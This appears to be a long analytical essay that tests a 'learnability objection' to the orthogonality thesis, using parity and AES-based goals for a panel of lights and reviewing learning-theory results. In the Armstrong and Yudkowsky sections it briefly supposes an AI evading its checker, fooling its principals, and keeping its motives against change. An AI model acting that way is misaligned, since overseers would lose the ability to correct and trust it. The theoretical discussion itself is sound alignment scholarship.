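| The SHA-512 hash of the state of the universe is 0 | Nobody can produce the examples | Infeasible | Infeasible |

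The majority goal uses the same kind of list as the parity goal, so the two descriptions are about equally long. Unlike in the parity goal, each chosen light affects how often the rule holds on random panels. The majority rule holds in 50 per cent of cases when a chosen light is on and in about 39 per cent when it is off. A light outside the set makes no difference, so one statistical query per light is enough to recover the whole list. The two goals differ in how hard they are to learn despite their similar descriptions, so the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to that difficulty.

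The encrypted goal is harder than the parity goal because no efficient learner can learn it. The parity goal arguably exposes only a weakness of one training method.

### A rule that is easy only with the key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a secret key. We can turn it into a goal for the panel by writing the state of the lights as 100 bits, adding 28 zeros, and encrypting the result with a 128-bit key k. A state meets the goal if the first bit of the output is 1. The specification consists of the published description of AES and the key, which is sixteen bytes long, three more than the list of lights. A laptop can check a state in far less than a millisecond. About half of all states meet the goal, so an agent with the key can flip switches at random, check each result, and expect to succeed after about two tries.

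Without the key, the verdicts look like coin tosses. Cryptographers call a family of functions with this property pseudorandom. *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* (Naor and Reingold, 2004) defines it as a family from which it is easy to pick a function and compute its values, but hard to tell that function from a truly random one.

It follows that nobody can learn the function from examples. If an efficient learner could study many verdicts and then predict the verdict on new panels 51 per cent of the time, we could use it to tell the cipher from a table of real coin tosses, one for each panel. With verdicts from the table, the learner would be right about half the time on new panels, whatever it did. A steady 51 per cent would therefore show that the verdicts came from the cipher, and the function would not be pseudorandom. Valiant used a less formal version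 of this argument in 1984 to conclude that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently.

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) shows how to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. Any generator of this kind will do (Bogdanov and Rosen, *Pseudorandom Functions*). Applied to the panel, the method stretches the key and cuts the result in half. It keeps the left half if light 1 is off and the right half if it is on. It then stretches that half, chooses again according to light 2, and continues through light 100. The first bit of the final string is the verdict. Each verdict takes only 100 rounds of stretching, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths.

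In the journal version, Goldreich and colleagues state that no efficient algorithm can tell these functions from random ones, even if it chooses the inputs whose values it sees. Turning on one light at a time, which reveals a parity in a hundred steps, doesn't work on these functions.

### What the cryptographic findings of 2026 change

All this rests on an unproved assumption. Goldreich and colleagues assumed that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Proving that they do would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. For AES in particular, the evidence is that cryptanalysts have tried for decades to break it and failed.

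AI systems have recently joined that effort. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a model had sped up the best attacks of their type on a shortened AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacks apply to 7 of the 10 rounds in AES-128, the version used here, and leave the full cipher unbroken. The earlier work they build on assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, 32 times the number of states the panel has.

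Anthropic's papers of 30 November 2026 concern lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes these papers from unpublished discoveries that AI companies had reported to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

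The available clues point away from AES. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably the algorithms affected. These belong to public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key or check a signature. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the guidance's examples of algorithms to look for, and all of them are public-key methods. The list is limited evidence, because the guidance covers only key establishment, signatures and certificates, where a cipher like AES would not appear anyway. As Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*, the guidance also does not say that the listed algorithms are broken.

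The agencies and the companies want everyone to move quickly to the post-quantum standards, which replace methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages. That recommendation is a better clue to what was found, because those standards would not help if AES were broken. AES would still encrypt the traffic itself. So nothing published by 5 December affects the AES goal, but because the findings are secret, nobody outside can rule out that they do. Naor and Reingold's own function would have been a riskier choice, because its security depends on a number-theoretic assumption that engineers often apply to elliptic curves.

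If AES were broken, another function could replace it. In a July comment that Willison (2026) quoted, the cryptographer Matthew Green mentioned "Impagliazzo's Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. The repeated-stretching construction would still work there. The example would fail only if no one-way functions existed. Even then, the reply to the learnability objection would hold, because the theorems behind the objection concern parities and gradient descent, and the parity goal needs no cryptographic assumption.

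### Goals that anyone can state and nobody can achieve

Yudkowsky's example of a hopeless goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitized representation of the quantum state of the universe equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a public procedure that turns any data into 512 bits that look random. The goal can be stated in one sentence, but no agent could obtain the state of the universe to compute the hash, let alone make the hash equal 0.

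A smaller version separates those two difficulties. In it, the goal is that the SHA-512 hash of the panel's state is all zeros. Any laptop can now check almost instantly whether a given state meets the goal. But if the hash behaves like a random function, the chance that even one of the panel's 2¹⁰⁰ states qualifies is about one in 10¹²⁴. Labelled examples would be easy to produce, but they would all be labelled 0. A learner that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on them without having learned anything about hashes.

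Changing the number of hash bits that must be zero also adjusts the difficulty of such a goal, while the description barely changes and the evaluator stays the same. If only the first 40 bits have to be zero, an agent needs about a trillion tries, or 18 minutes at a billion tries per second. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected time.

Yudkowsky does not count the hopeless version against the orthogonality thesis, because he claims only that agents are "as tractable as their goals". An agent that receives a specification does not have to infer the rule, but it still has to find a way to satisfy it, which for the parity goal means flipping at most one switch.

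### Sealed envelopes and vague words

A specification is a text or program from which one can work out whether any given case satisfies the goal. Some phrases identify a goal without meeting this definition. Suppose a user types, "Follow the rule in the sealed envelope on the desk." The instruction is unambiguous because there is exactly one such rule. But it merely points to a specification, so an agent that has only this sentence cannot tell whether any state of the panel is right.

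If the agent can open the envelope and read the rule, it has the specification in its context. If a clerk keeps the envelope and answers only "yes" or "no" about particular panels, the agent must again learn from verdicts. Its success then depends on the rule, since it could recover a parity but not the AES goal.

The definition also has to deal with texts that determine every verdict but make the verdicts infeasible to work out. One example is the instruction "use AES with the key that produces the following 200 verdicts". Two hundred verdicts are almost certain to fit only one 128-bit key, so the text determines the goal completely. But to find the key by brute force, an agent would have to search about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. If such a text counted as a specification, the contrast with labelled examples would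 disappear. "Worked out" therefore has to mean worked out with feasible effort, by an evaluator that exists before the text arrives. By this standard, 120 labelled patterns together with the statement that the rule is a parity are a specification for an agent that can do Gaussian elimination, but not for a learner restricted to statistical queries.

A description can also fail because its words are vague. If the goal is to keep the panel "fairly bright", a panel with 90 lights on passes and one with 10 fails, but it is unclear whether one with 45 passes. Valiant let his programs return "undetermined" as well as 1 and 0 to handle missing inputs. The same third value would suit the borderline cases of a vague goal, and the description would then specify the goal only for the clear cases.

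An agent acting on a panel with 45 lights on must still treat it as either bright enough or not. Two agents with the same instruction may set the threshold at 40 and 60 lights, so they have the same s but different evaluators and, in effect, different goals. The lights goal largely avoids this problem because it needs only a list of numbers and the word "odd". With "bright", much of the goal is in the evaluator, and a language model learned its sense of that word from examples.

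## The learnability objection to the orthogonality thesis, premise by premise

Theorists have published many proofs about parities, and philosophers have published many attacks on the orthogonality thesis, but nobody seems to have published an argument that uses the proofs against the thesis. The learnability objection is therefore a reconstruction. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The final goals of a trained agent are functions that gradient descent has instilled in it from labels or rewards.
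2. Gradient descent can learn from labels or rewards only what a learner could learn from statistical queries.
3. Some goals, such as having an odd number of the chosen lights on, are beyond any such learner.
4. So no trained agent, however intelligent, can have those goals.

The closest published claim comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a remark that Yudkowsky reports. Christiano thinks it fairly likely, though not the most likely case, that only some tractable goals can stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself. One possible reason is that a system that retrains itself can only supervise goals that are direct functions of its sense data. The lights goal has the opposite problem, because anyone with the list can supervise it perfectly, but an ordinary network learns almost nothing from the labels.

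Armstrong distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for the machines people build. "Convergence" would mean that all superintelligences of human design end up with one of a few goals, and "incompleteness" would mean that there are large categories of goals they cannot have. The learnability objection is a claim of incompleteness. Armstrong accepts that incompleteness would contradict the thesis, and that his arguments work less well against incompleteness than against convergence.

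The objection concerns a large category of goals. Armstrong's version of the thesis covers only goals of feasible complexity, which excludes most functions of 100 lights because writing down an arbitrary one takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits. But there are about 10²⁹ parities of 50 of those lights, and each can be written in thirteen bytes, so the thesis ought to cover them.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about statistical queries is false as stated. Abbe and Sandon proved their negative result for gradient descent on full averages or large batches, and the result no longer holds when the batches are small enough.

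Learning from rewards weakens the premise further, because the agent chooses what gets judged. Suppose an agent can press every switch and receives a reward whenever it leaves an odd number of the chosen lights on. Half of all patterns qualify, so training only has to find one of them and reinforce it. A single statistical query, for the average reward after leaving a given pattern, is enough to determine whether that pattern qualifies. The trained agent would succeed from any starting position, and so pass Armstrong's informal test for having the goal, even though its weights would not encode the list of chosen lights. It would fail if one of those lights jammed in the wrong position.

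The bound matters for an agent that has to judge patterns it did not choose. If the panel starts in a random state and the agent may flip at most one switch, an agent that knows nothing about the list will succeed about half the time, whatever it does.

The statistical query bound also falls short of the premise that some goals are out of reach. The premise requires a single parity that every training method fails to learn, but the bound shows only that each method fails to learn some parity, which can differ between methods. No parity defeats every method, because anyone who knows the set of lights can start a network at the right solution. Shoshani and Shamir's result for fixed parities covers only one kind of network and random start. The general bound therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that no single method can instil every parity goal from labels.

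An objector can repair both premises by changing the example to the AES goal, in which the encrypted state of the panel must begin with a 1. Suppose also that someone draws the key at random after the developers have chosen their network, starting weights and training method. If the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can predict the verdicts, whatever its batch size. The objection then depends on a standard cryptographic assumption and on the premise that an agent's goals come from labels or rewards.

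That remaining premise is most natural for a network trained from start to finish on one task. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* comes close to defending it in general. The essay argues for "goal reductionism", the view that talk of an AI's goals is a way of classifying its behaviour. Gradient descent shapes nearly all AI systems to imitate some body of data, so if the data show the pursuit of a goal, a system that imitates them well will seem to pursue a similar one. Goals would then come from training data, as the objection requires. But training data can also show people carrying out written instructions. A system that imitates this well will act differently for each list of lights it reads, including lists absent from the data. The essay leaves open how such patterns affect the long-term behaviour of agents built on language models.

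Rewards also cannot express every goal, however capable the learner is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function has to rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good. It therefore cannot express a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable, as a person might refuse to rank a friendship against a sum of money. If labels and rewards were the only ways to give an agent a goal, this limit alone would make some goals unavailable. The paper recommends being open to other languages for describing goals.

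### The objection against each claim called orthogonality

Refuting Bostrom's possibility claim requires a goal that no possible agent could pursue. The bound cannot show that such a goal exists, because it covers only one way of making agents. Yudkowsky says that the thesis is about the whole space of designs and is "not meant to be true of every particular agent architecture". An engineer could, for example, write the list for the lights goal into a program by hand.

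The program could even get all its intelligence from training. Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A simpler AI with a goal G could query the oracle about each available action and take the one that serves G best. Together, the two would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. For the panel, the simpler part could be a few lines of code that hold the list, query a trained model about what each switch does, and count. An objector who still maintains that trained intelligence cannot be combined with the lights goal must require the goal to be inside the trained network.

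The possibility claim is immune to the learnability objection, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that it is too weak to matter much in practice, and that arguments for it have almost no bearing on which goals are likely. If so, a defender of orthogonality cannot use the possibility claim to answer an objection about what training will probably produce.

Yudkowsky's strong form adds that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than finding actions that achieve it. This claim is about the thinking an existing agent has to do, not the difficulty of creating the agent. An agent that already has the list has 49 additions to do and at most one switch to flip, so the difficulty of learning the list from labels is irrelevant to the claim.

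The objection could still count against the strong form if agents have trouble passing on their goals, since Yudkowsky accepts that a special difficulty in building successors with the same goal would count against his position. Suppose an agent can make successors only by training ordinary networks on its own verdicts. If its goal is that more than half of the chosen lights be on, the successors will learn it. If its goal is that an odd number of them be on, they won't, although the two goals are about equally easy to pursue. But an agent that can write down the list of chosen lights and give it to its successor avoids the difficulty. The objection therefore counts against the strong form only if agents can pass on goals only through labels.

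Runtime orthogonality is the ability of one agent to switch between goals. Whether the bound limits this ability depends on how the agent takes in a new goal. If the agent must be retrained on labelled panels, the bound applies to every change of goal, and the agent can switch between majority goals but not between parity goals. If it instead reads a list that specifies the goal, the bound doesn't apply.

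The objection is strongest against forecasts about the goals that training will produce in practice. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* states one such claim, the "process orthogonality thesis". It holds that developing an AI involves one process that builds intelligence and another that builds goals, and that each can vary widely without much affecting how well the other works. If labels were the only means of building goals, this would be false, because changing the goal from majority to parity would make an easy training problem infeasible. A commenter on the essay had already rejected the strong version on the simpler ground that an agent has to learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training. The parity result adds a case where the dependence is provable.

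Two objections from 2026 also target claims about real systems but do not rest on learnability. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that an agent devoted to something like paperclips must keep translating that concept into new terms as its picture of the world changes, and will lose to rivals that value intelligence itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that an intelligence without such values would have too many possible outcomes to evaluate.

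### From being paid to wanting

Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would then ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. These are factual questions that present no special intellectual difficulty. People would still harvest and eat food, since they would see that starving workers make no paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so Yudkowsky concludes that it could be at least as good at making them as the paid humans.

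The aliens mention paperclips in their offer, so the people have a description of the goal from the start. Suppose instead that the aliens set the panel of lights to a random pattern each morning, let a worker flip at most one switch, and pay a million dollars if the result satisfies a secret rule. The payments are now labels. If the rule is the lights goal and the worker suspects a parity, the worker can leave the panel alone for 120 days, record which patterns earn money, and find the list by Gaussian elimination. If the rule is the AES goal, the worker will be paid on about half of all days forever, and a larger payment would not change that. With the key, the worker could use a laptop to check all 101 patterns within reach and would practically never miss a payment.

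In both versions the pay gives the worker a motive, but the worker can pursue the AES goal competently only after getting the description. So the argument from paid agents supports the view that pursuing a described, tractable goal takes no special kind of mind. It isn't evidence that training on verdicts could give an agent a goal that nobody has described to it.

The step from being paid to wanting also needs support, because a paid worker has a different final goal. The worker would stop making paperclips if the payments stopped, and might prefer to fool the aliens if that were easier. Armstrong had earlier suggested building the motive into the machine. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman orders, without becoming less intelligent, and Armstrong proposes putting both roles into one AI. One part is a human-level AI that cares about its own survival.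 The other part checks whether the goal is being met, and punishes or erases the first if it is not. The checking part can be very simple, and for the lights goal it would be the evaluator with its list.

If the checking part of Armstrong's construction only punishes, the working part must infer the rule from the punishments, which is again learning from labels. The construction therefore works for the AES goal only if the working part can read the key or question the checking part before it acts.

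A system of this kind, as a whole, pursues the goal, but one of its parts does so only because it is forced to. Armstrong expects that a part resembling a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. This is a guess based on human psychology, and an AI might instead look for a way around the checker.

Yudkowsky describes how the step from being paid to make paperclips to wanting them could fail. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might have to be unable to notice how pointless they are, and this might limit its intelligence in a way that a paid agent's would not be limited. He replies that a paperclip maximizer would judge any change to its motives by how many paperclips would result, so it could see that its goal is strange without having a reason to give it up. This is convincing for an agent that already makes all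 its choices that way. But developers would first have to train such an agent, and a thought experiment about pay cannot show that they can.

### What it costs to be able to switch goals

Millidge's case against runtime orthogonality depends on when a system does its computation. In an earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he contrasts two methods. In direct optimization, the system works out a response to each situation as it arises, for example by searching through possible moves. In amortized optimization, it learns from many solved cases a function that goes straight from situation to response. Learning this function takes far more computation than using it. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. The rules of chess are a specification, so the example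 also shows that a system with enough computing power can use a specification instead of learning from a large set of examples.

*Orthogonality is expensive* explains how amortization reduces flexibility. A policy trained on one reward may be very bad for another. Training from start to finish on a single reward, as in the original deep Q-learning systems, reduces flexibility further because the network learns only the facts about the world that matter for that reward and cannot recover the rest. Developers accept these losses because planning every step from scratch takes so much computation. A fully flexible system would have to keep information useful only for other goals and forgo shortcuts that suit its current one.

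In the lights example, a machine wired for one set of 50 lights needs 49 additions to reach a verdict. A machine that accepts any list needs 100 multiplications and 99 additions, about four times as many operations, and can switch among 2¹⁰⁰ goals. The increase is small because one short evaluator works for all of these goals. A machine that could take on any function of the lights would need room for a specification of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, which no computer has. Millidge is therefore right that full flexibility requires prohibitive resources, but flexibility over goals that people can write down may require far fewer.

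The panel is an unusually favourable case because the agent needs to know almost nothing about the world. An agent that might have to plan a wedding or repair a database needs a great deal of knowledge, much of which it won't use in any one task. Language models acquire much of that knowledge in pre-training, before anyone has chosen a task for them. Developers have a reason to pay for this training when they sell one model for many uses. Millidge recommends specialization only for agents with one task or a small range of similar tasks.

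Readers disagreed about whether his argument affects the orthogonality thesis. One reader, discussing *Orthogonality is expensive* on another forum, objected that the thesis is only about which AIs are possible, so even if switching goals within one machine is difficult, someone could still build a dangerous machine another way. Another replied that this version of the thesis is trivially true, and that arguments about AI risk usually depend on a stronger claim, such as that an AI could keep a silly goal as its intelligence grows. A commenter on the original post suggested that specialization makes some goals easier to instil than others. On this view, it is easy to make a game-playing agent seek power and hard to make it enjoy banter, while the reverse is true of a chat system.

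*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses Millidge's argument to predict that trained AIs will not have a separate "goal slot" whose contents one could replace. As evidence, it notes that networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than assemblies of separately trained modules. It also argues that a goal slot might not control the system's behaviour. In its example, a language model proposes several plans for a hospital operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system's behaviour depends on the plans the model proposes as well as on the classifier.

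How much this matters depends on the goal. Suppose a language model proposes ten random patterns for the panel and an evaluator picks one that meets the goal. For the lights goal, all ten will fail only about once in 1,024 attempts, so the evaluator will almost always have a suitable pattern to pick. If the goal is instead a pattern whose SHA-512 hash begins with 40 zeros, all ten will almost always fail. Attaching an evaluator to a trained model therefore gives the combined system a goal only to the extent that the model can propose actions that achieve it.

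Agents that take their task from a prompt partly answer Millidge's objection. The prompt serves as a goal slot even though the network has no separate module for goals, and a user can replace the text in seconds. But these agents also support his point about computation. They often need a chain of thought to carry out an unfamiliar instruction, and *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* classes this kind of prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization, which takes extra computation every time. Their flexibility also has limits. The commenter who proposed that language models can take up any plausible human goal also said that this is most true before developers apply reinforcement learning based on outcomes. A new prompt changes an agent's task, but it may not change the agent's final goal.

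### What the reply has to establish

The reply to the learnability objection is to deny premise 1. Training doesn't have to supply the function that defines an agent's goal. It can instead supply a general ability to work out what descriptions require and a tendency to act on the result, and a description can then supply the particular goal. The agent is then never trained to learn the rule for one set of lights, so it doesn't matter how hard that rule is to learn from labels.

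*The subset parity learning problem* makes a similar point about abilities, arguing that the parity result implies no limit on the mathematical ability of language models. An advanced model might find the hidden lights using mathematics it has read about, without any gradient updates on parity examples. It would still be inferring the rule from verdicts, which is impossible for the AES goal. The reply about goals also covers the AES goal, because the agent receives the key.

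For the reply to succeed, four things must be true:

- **The agent can compute the described goal.** A model that reads the list correctly but miscounts the lights does not have a working evaluator, and its training may have left it unable to count reliably.
- **The description can last.** A prompt may disappear at the end of a session. For the lights to be a stable goal, the list must go on guiding the agent, through its weights or through some text that it keeps consulting.
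- **The words carry the intended meaning.** The agent learned its vocabulary from examples. If a description relies on a concept that training could not teach, the learnability objection applies to that concept.
- **Pursuing the goal counts as holding it.** An agent might keep the number of lights odd only because it has a final goal of following instructions, much as an attendant might do it for wages.

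An agent can switch between tasks at runtime if it can compute each described goal and the words mean what the user intended. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so using described goals to defend it for trained agents requires all four conditions, not just these two.

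## How a trained model can compute a goal it could not have learned from labels

An agent can pursue a described goal only if it can compute what the description requires. For the lights, it must compute U(s, x) from the list s and the panel state x. A model that writes down intermediate results can compute the parity of 50 listed lights, even if it cannot learn the parity of 50 hidden ones from labels, because each intermediate result depends on only a few bits.

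### One easy step, repeated

Start with a result of 0 and go through the lights in order. At each light, flip the result if the light is both chosen and on, and otherwise copy it. In symbols, with r₀ = 0,

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + sᵢxᵢ (mod 2).

Take a panel of eight lights on which lights 2, 3, 5 and 8 are the chosen ones, and all the lights except 3 and 6 are on. The chain then looks like this:

| Light | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
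|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (sᵢ) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On (xᵢ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result so far (rᵢ) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result changes at lights 2, 5 and 8 and ends at 1, so an odd number of the chosen lights are on.

Each step depends on three bits: the previous result, whether the light is chosen, and whether it is on. Three bits have eight combinations, so there are only 256 possible rules. A learner shown random steps with their results needs about 22 examples on average to see all eight combinations. A panel of 100 lights takes 100 steps, but each step is one of the eight cases in the table, so no step is harder.

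The weakness of a long chain is that mistakes carry forward. One wrong step reverses every later result until another mistake happens to reverse it back. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, give the probability that the final verdict is wrong after k steps, if each step goes wrong independently with probability η:

½(1 − (1 − 2η)ᵏ).

The steps are easy to learn, but the model has to learn them almost perfectly. If it gets one step in 100 wrong, it will misjudge a panel of 100 lights about 43 per cent of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. With one mistake in 1,000 steps it will be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and with one in 10,000 it will be wrong 1 per cent of the time.

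### Can training find the evaluator?

The evaluator U is one fixed function whose 200-bit input consists of the list and the pattern. The statistical query bound applies only when there is a large class of possible targets, so it limits how well a network can learn a hidden set of lights from labels but does not limit how well it can learn U.

A network trained only on end verdicts, meaning random lists and patterns paired with a 1 or a 0 and no workings, would probably stay at chance on U. When the lists and patterns are both random, U's correlation with each of the 2²⁰⁰ parities of its inputs is exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in size, so no small group of input bits gives a useful hint of the verdict. Shoshani and Shamir proved that a particular kind of network can fail to learn even a single fixed parity. Their theorem doesn't cover U, which multiplies its inputs before adding them and so is not a parity,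 but U looks no easier to learn. This is an inference from the lack of a signal, and there seems to be no proof for U itself.

Easier examples could supply the missing signal. If a list contains one chosen light, the verdict is the state of that light, and a network can learn to look it up. A list of two lights needs one addition, and each further light adds one more.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that easy examples have this effect in a different task. The input lists the links of two chains of points in jumbled order and names a starting point. The model, a transformer with one simplified layer, has to find the end of that point's chain. It may write down other points before it answers, but only a correct final answer earns a reward.

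If enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, reinforcement learning teaches the model to follow the links one by one. The number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with the chain's length, and the trained model can also follow chains from much further back than the starting points in its training data. It learns this direct route even though moving back and forth along the chain could earn almost the same reward. If the share of examples that start near the end shrinks toward zero, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after exponentially long training.

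Short lists of lights would correspond to starting points near the end of a chain, so rewards for correct verdicts on a mixture of short and long lists could plausibly teach a model the step-by-step method for U. But the proof is about following links, and nobody appears to have extended it to U.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a task closer to the lights example, the parity of all d bits of the input, which is U with every light on the list. The training data mix short sequences with long ones that contain a chain of thought. When the long sequences are rare, a transformer trained only to predict the next token needs extreme amounts of data or computation, but one then trained with reinforcement learning generalizes. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that this two-stage training learns parity efficiently unless the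 share of long sequences is exponentially small in d, so a few worked examples are enough in that setting, though the theorem does require some.

Real language models train on text that includes many worked sums, explanations of odd and even numbers, and programs that count things. They can compute U by combining skills learned from this text, so it may not matter much in practice whether they could have learned U from final verdicts alone.

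### Supplying the workings but hiding the set

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a learner that receives more than labels but less than a description. The set of relevant bits stays hidden, but each training example includes the intermediate results of the calculation. Of the d bits in an input, k count towards the parity. Because k is a power of two, the calculation forms a balanced binary tree, with k − 1 additions in total. With eight relevant bits, the first level combines them in pairs into four results, the next combines those into two, and the last gives the parity.

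They first proved that final labels alone are not enough. The hidden set is random, and k grows in proportion to d. The learner sees only the gradient of its average error over n examples, and each gradient has a small inaccuracy, which may be the least helpful one possible. Bits and labels are +1 or −1, so a model that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of exactly 1. If n grows exponentially with d and the inaccuracies are exponentially small, no method that uses a polynomial number of gradients can bring the expected squared error below 1 by more than an exponentially small amount.

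The guarantee is weaker for more realistic amounts of data. Suppose the gradients of the model's output have size at most of order d^a, each gradient has an error of order d^(−b), and the learner uses at most about d^c gradients. If n is at least of order d^(4a+4b+2c+2e+1), the expected squared error stays above 1 minus a term of order d^(−e).

The theorem gets stronger as the data increase. In a small sample, two different parities agree by chance on slightly more or less than half of the examples, and these deviations leave some information about the target in the gradient. A larger sample averages them out. The theorem also requires the model to process each example separately. A method that compared examples with one another could use Gaussian elimination, which Kim and Suzuki point out needs only about d examples.

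The network in their positive results is a transformer with one layer. It has a position for each input bit and another for each of the k − 1 intermediate results. To fill in a new position, it takes a weighted average of earlier positions and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the weight is split equally between two positions holding a and b, the average is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they agree. Hence

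φ((a + b)/2) = ab,

which is the parity of the two bits. The network then runs again on its own output until the tree is complete. The addition of two bits is therefore built in, and training only has to discover which two earlier positions each step should combine.

The first positive theorem uses teacher forcing, which trains the network by giving it the correct earlier results at every step, regardless of what it produced. If d is large enough and n grows slightly faster than d², a single very large gradient step from zero weights is enough to learn any of the parities. The remaining error shrinks as d grows.

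One step can be enough because the right pair stands out clearly in the gradient. Suppose that positions a and b feed into a result c. Then the product abc equals 1 in every example, and its sum over n examples is n. For a wrong pair, the product is generally −1 as often as +1, so the sum is only about √(n log d). With 50 chosen lights, the learner would have to find the right pair for each of 49 results, with at most about 11,000 possible pairs for each. Without the workings, it would have to search for one set among 10²⁹.

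The proven gap between learning with and without workings is smaller than this comparison suggests. Kim and Suzuki compare the two when the number of examples, n, grows like d^(11+ε), where d is the number of lights and ε is any positive number. For 100 lights, d¹¹ is 10²² examples. With workings, one step is enough, but without them the theorem only guarantees that the learner needs more than roughly d^(ε/4) gradients. The gap becomes exponential only when the number of examples is also exponential.

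In Kim and Suzuki's other positive theorem, the network builds each step on its own earlier results. Early mistakes would then corrupt all later steps, so they added safeguards. Each level of the tree draws only on lower levels. A filter also sets later results to zero until the level below produces informative outputs, which the network checks on random unlabelled bit strings. After every update, the training program rounds the weights to whole numbers. The network then learns one level per update and finishes in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 relevant bits. Training still compares each intermediate result with the correct one, so someone has to supply the correct results here as well.

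Kim and Suzuki also ran experiments with 100,000 examples of 64-bit inputs, of which 8, 16 or 32 bits were relevant. They used small learning rates instead of the huge steps in the theorems. A network that saw only the final labels failed in every case, and extra layers didn't help. A network trained on the workings with teacher forcing learned every time. Without teacher forcing, it succeeded with 8 relevant bits but failed with 16 and 32, because its errors accumulated. With the consistency filter added, it also learned the larger cases, one level of the tree after another.

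These results support the idea that easy steps can add up to a function that a network could not learn from labels. They do not show that a network can discover a hidden set from labels alone, because anyone who writes out correct workings must already know the set, and the workings reveal it. Suppose a teacher adds the chosen lights one at a time, always in the same order. The change from each result to the next is then the state of one chosen light, and a learner can look for the light that always matches it. A wrong light matches by chance in half of the examples. After 20 worked examples, the probability that any wrong light still matches any of the 50 steps is below half a per cent. Twenty examples can reveal the whole set because each contains 50 bits of workings, compared with one bit in a bare label.

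### Workings from several sources

Kim and Suzuki's workings all follow one scheme, unlike text written by people. Joshi and colleagues studied what happens when several sources, or "thinkers", explain the same function using different intermediate steps. Every source is correct, and they all reach the same final answers.

The main results concern a simple next-bit predictor, which writes a 1 if a weighted sum of the most recent bits is at least zero and a 0 otherwise. It applies this rule repeatedly, and the last bit it writes is the answer. If all the workings come from one source, a learner can find suitable weights efficiently by linear programming. With just two sources, if the choice of source depends on the input in a way that is hard to predict, no efficient learner can reliably do better than chance by any fixed margin, even if it knows which source wrote each training example.

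The proof uses two sources that give steps along with each answer. Anyone could reconstruct the first source's steps from the answer when the answer is 0, and the second source's steps when the answer is 1. If each source contributes only those examples, the learner gains nothing beyond the labels, which come from a cryptographic function that no efficient learner can predict.

A random mixture of sources can be equally unhelpful. Suppose the workings contain exactly one 1 when the answer is 1, with each source putting it in a different place, and the workings are all zeros when the answer is 0. In an unsorted mixture, the 1 appears at a random place, so a learner could have generated such workings from the labels alone. The number of sources this proof needs grows slowly with the size of the problem, though Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two would be enough. Both hardness theorems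 depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions. In one version, the assumption is that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and in another, it is that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

Sorting the data removes the second difficulty, because a modest number of examples from any one source is enough to learn from. Joshi and colleagues also give an efficient method for a learner that can ask for workings. In each round, the learner picks a small batch of examples, including many it currently gets wrong, and receives workings for the whole batch from one source. It then combines the predictors from all the rounds by weighted vote. The source may change from round to round, and the number of workings needed per round doesn't depend on how accurate the final predictor has to be.

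The hardness results do not apply to the lights goal. Joshi and colleagues considered workings that add the k hidden bits one at a time, where an adversary may choose any of the k! possible orders for each example. Whatever the order, the running result changes once for each chosen light that is on, so a learner can count the changes to find how many chosen lights are on. The other lights have no effect on this count, so the learner can identify the chosen lights by their correlation with it. This method needs on the order of k log d examples, compared with log d when the order is fixed, and it works even if some of the steps contain random errors.

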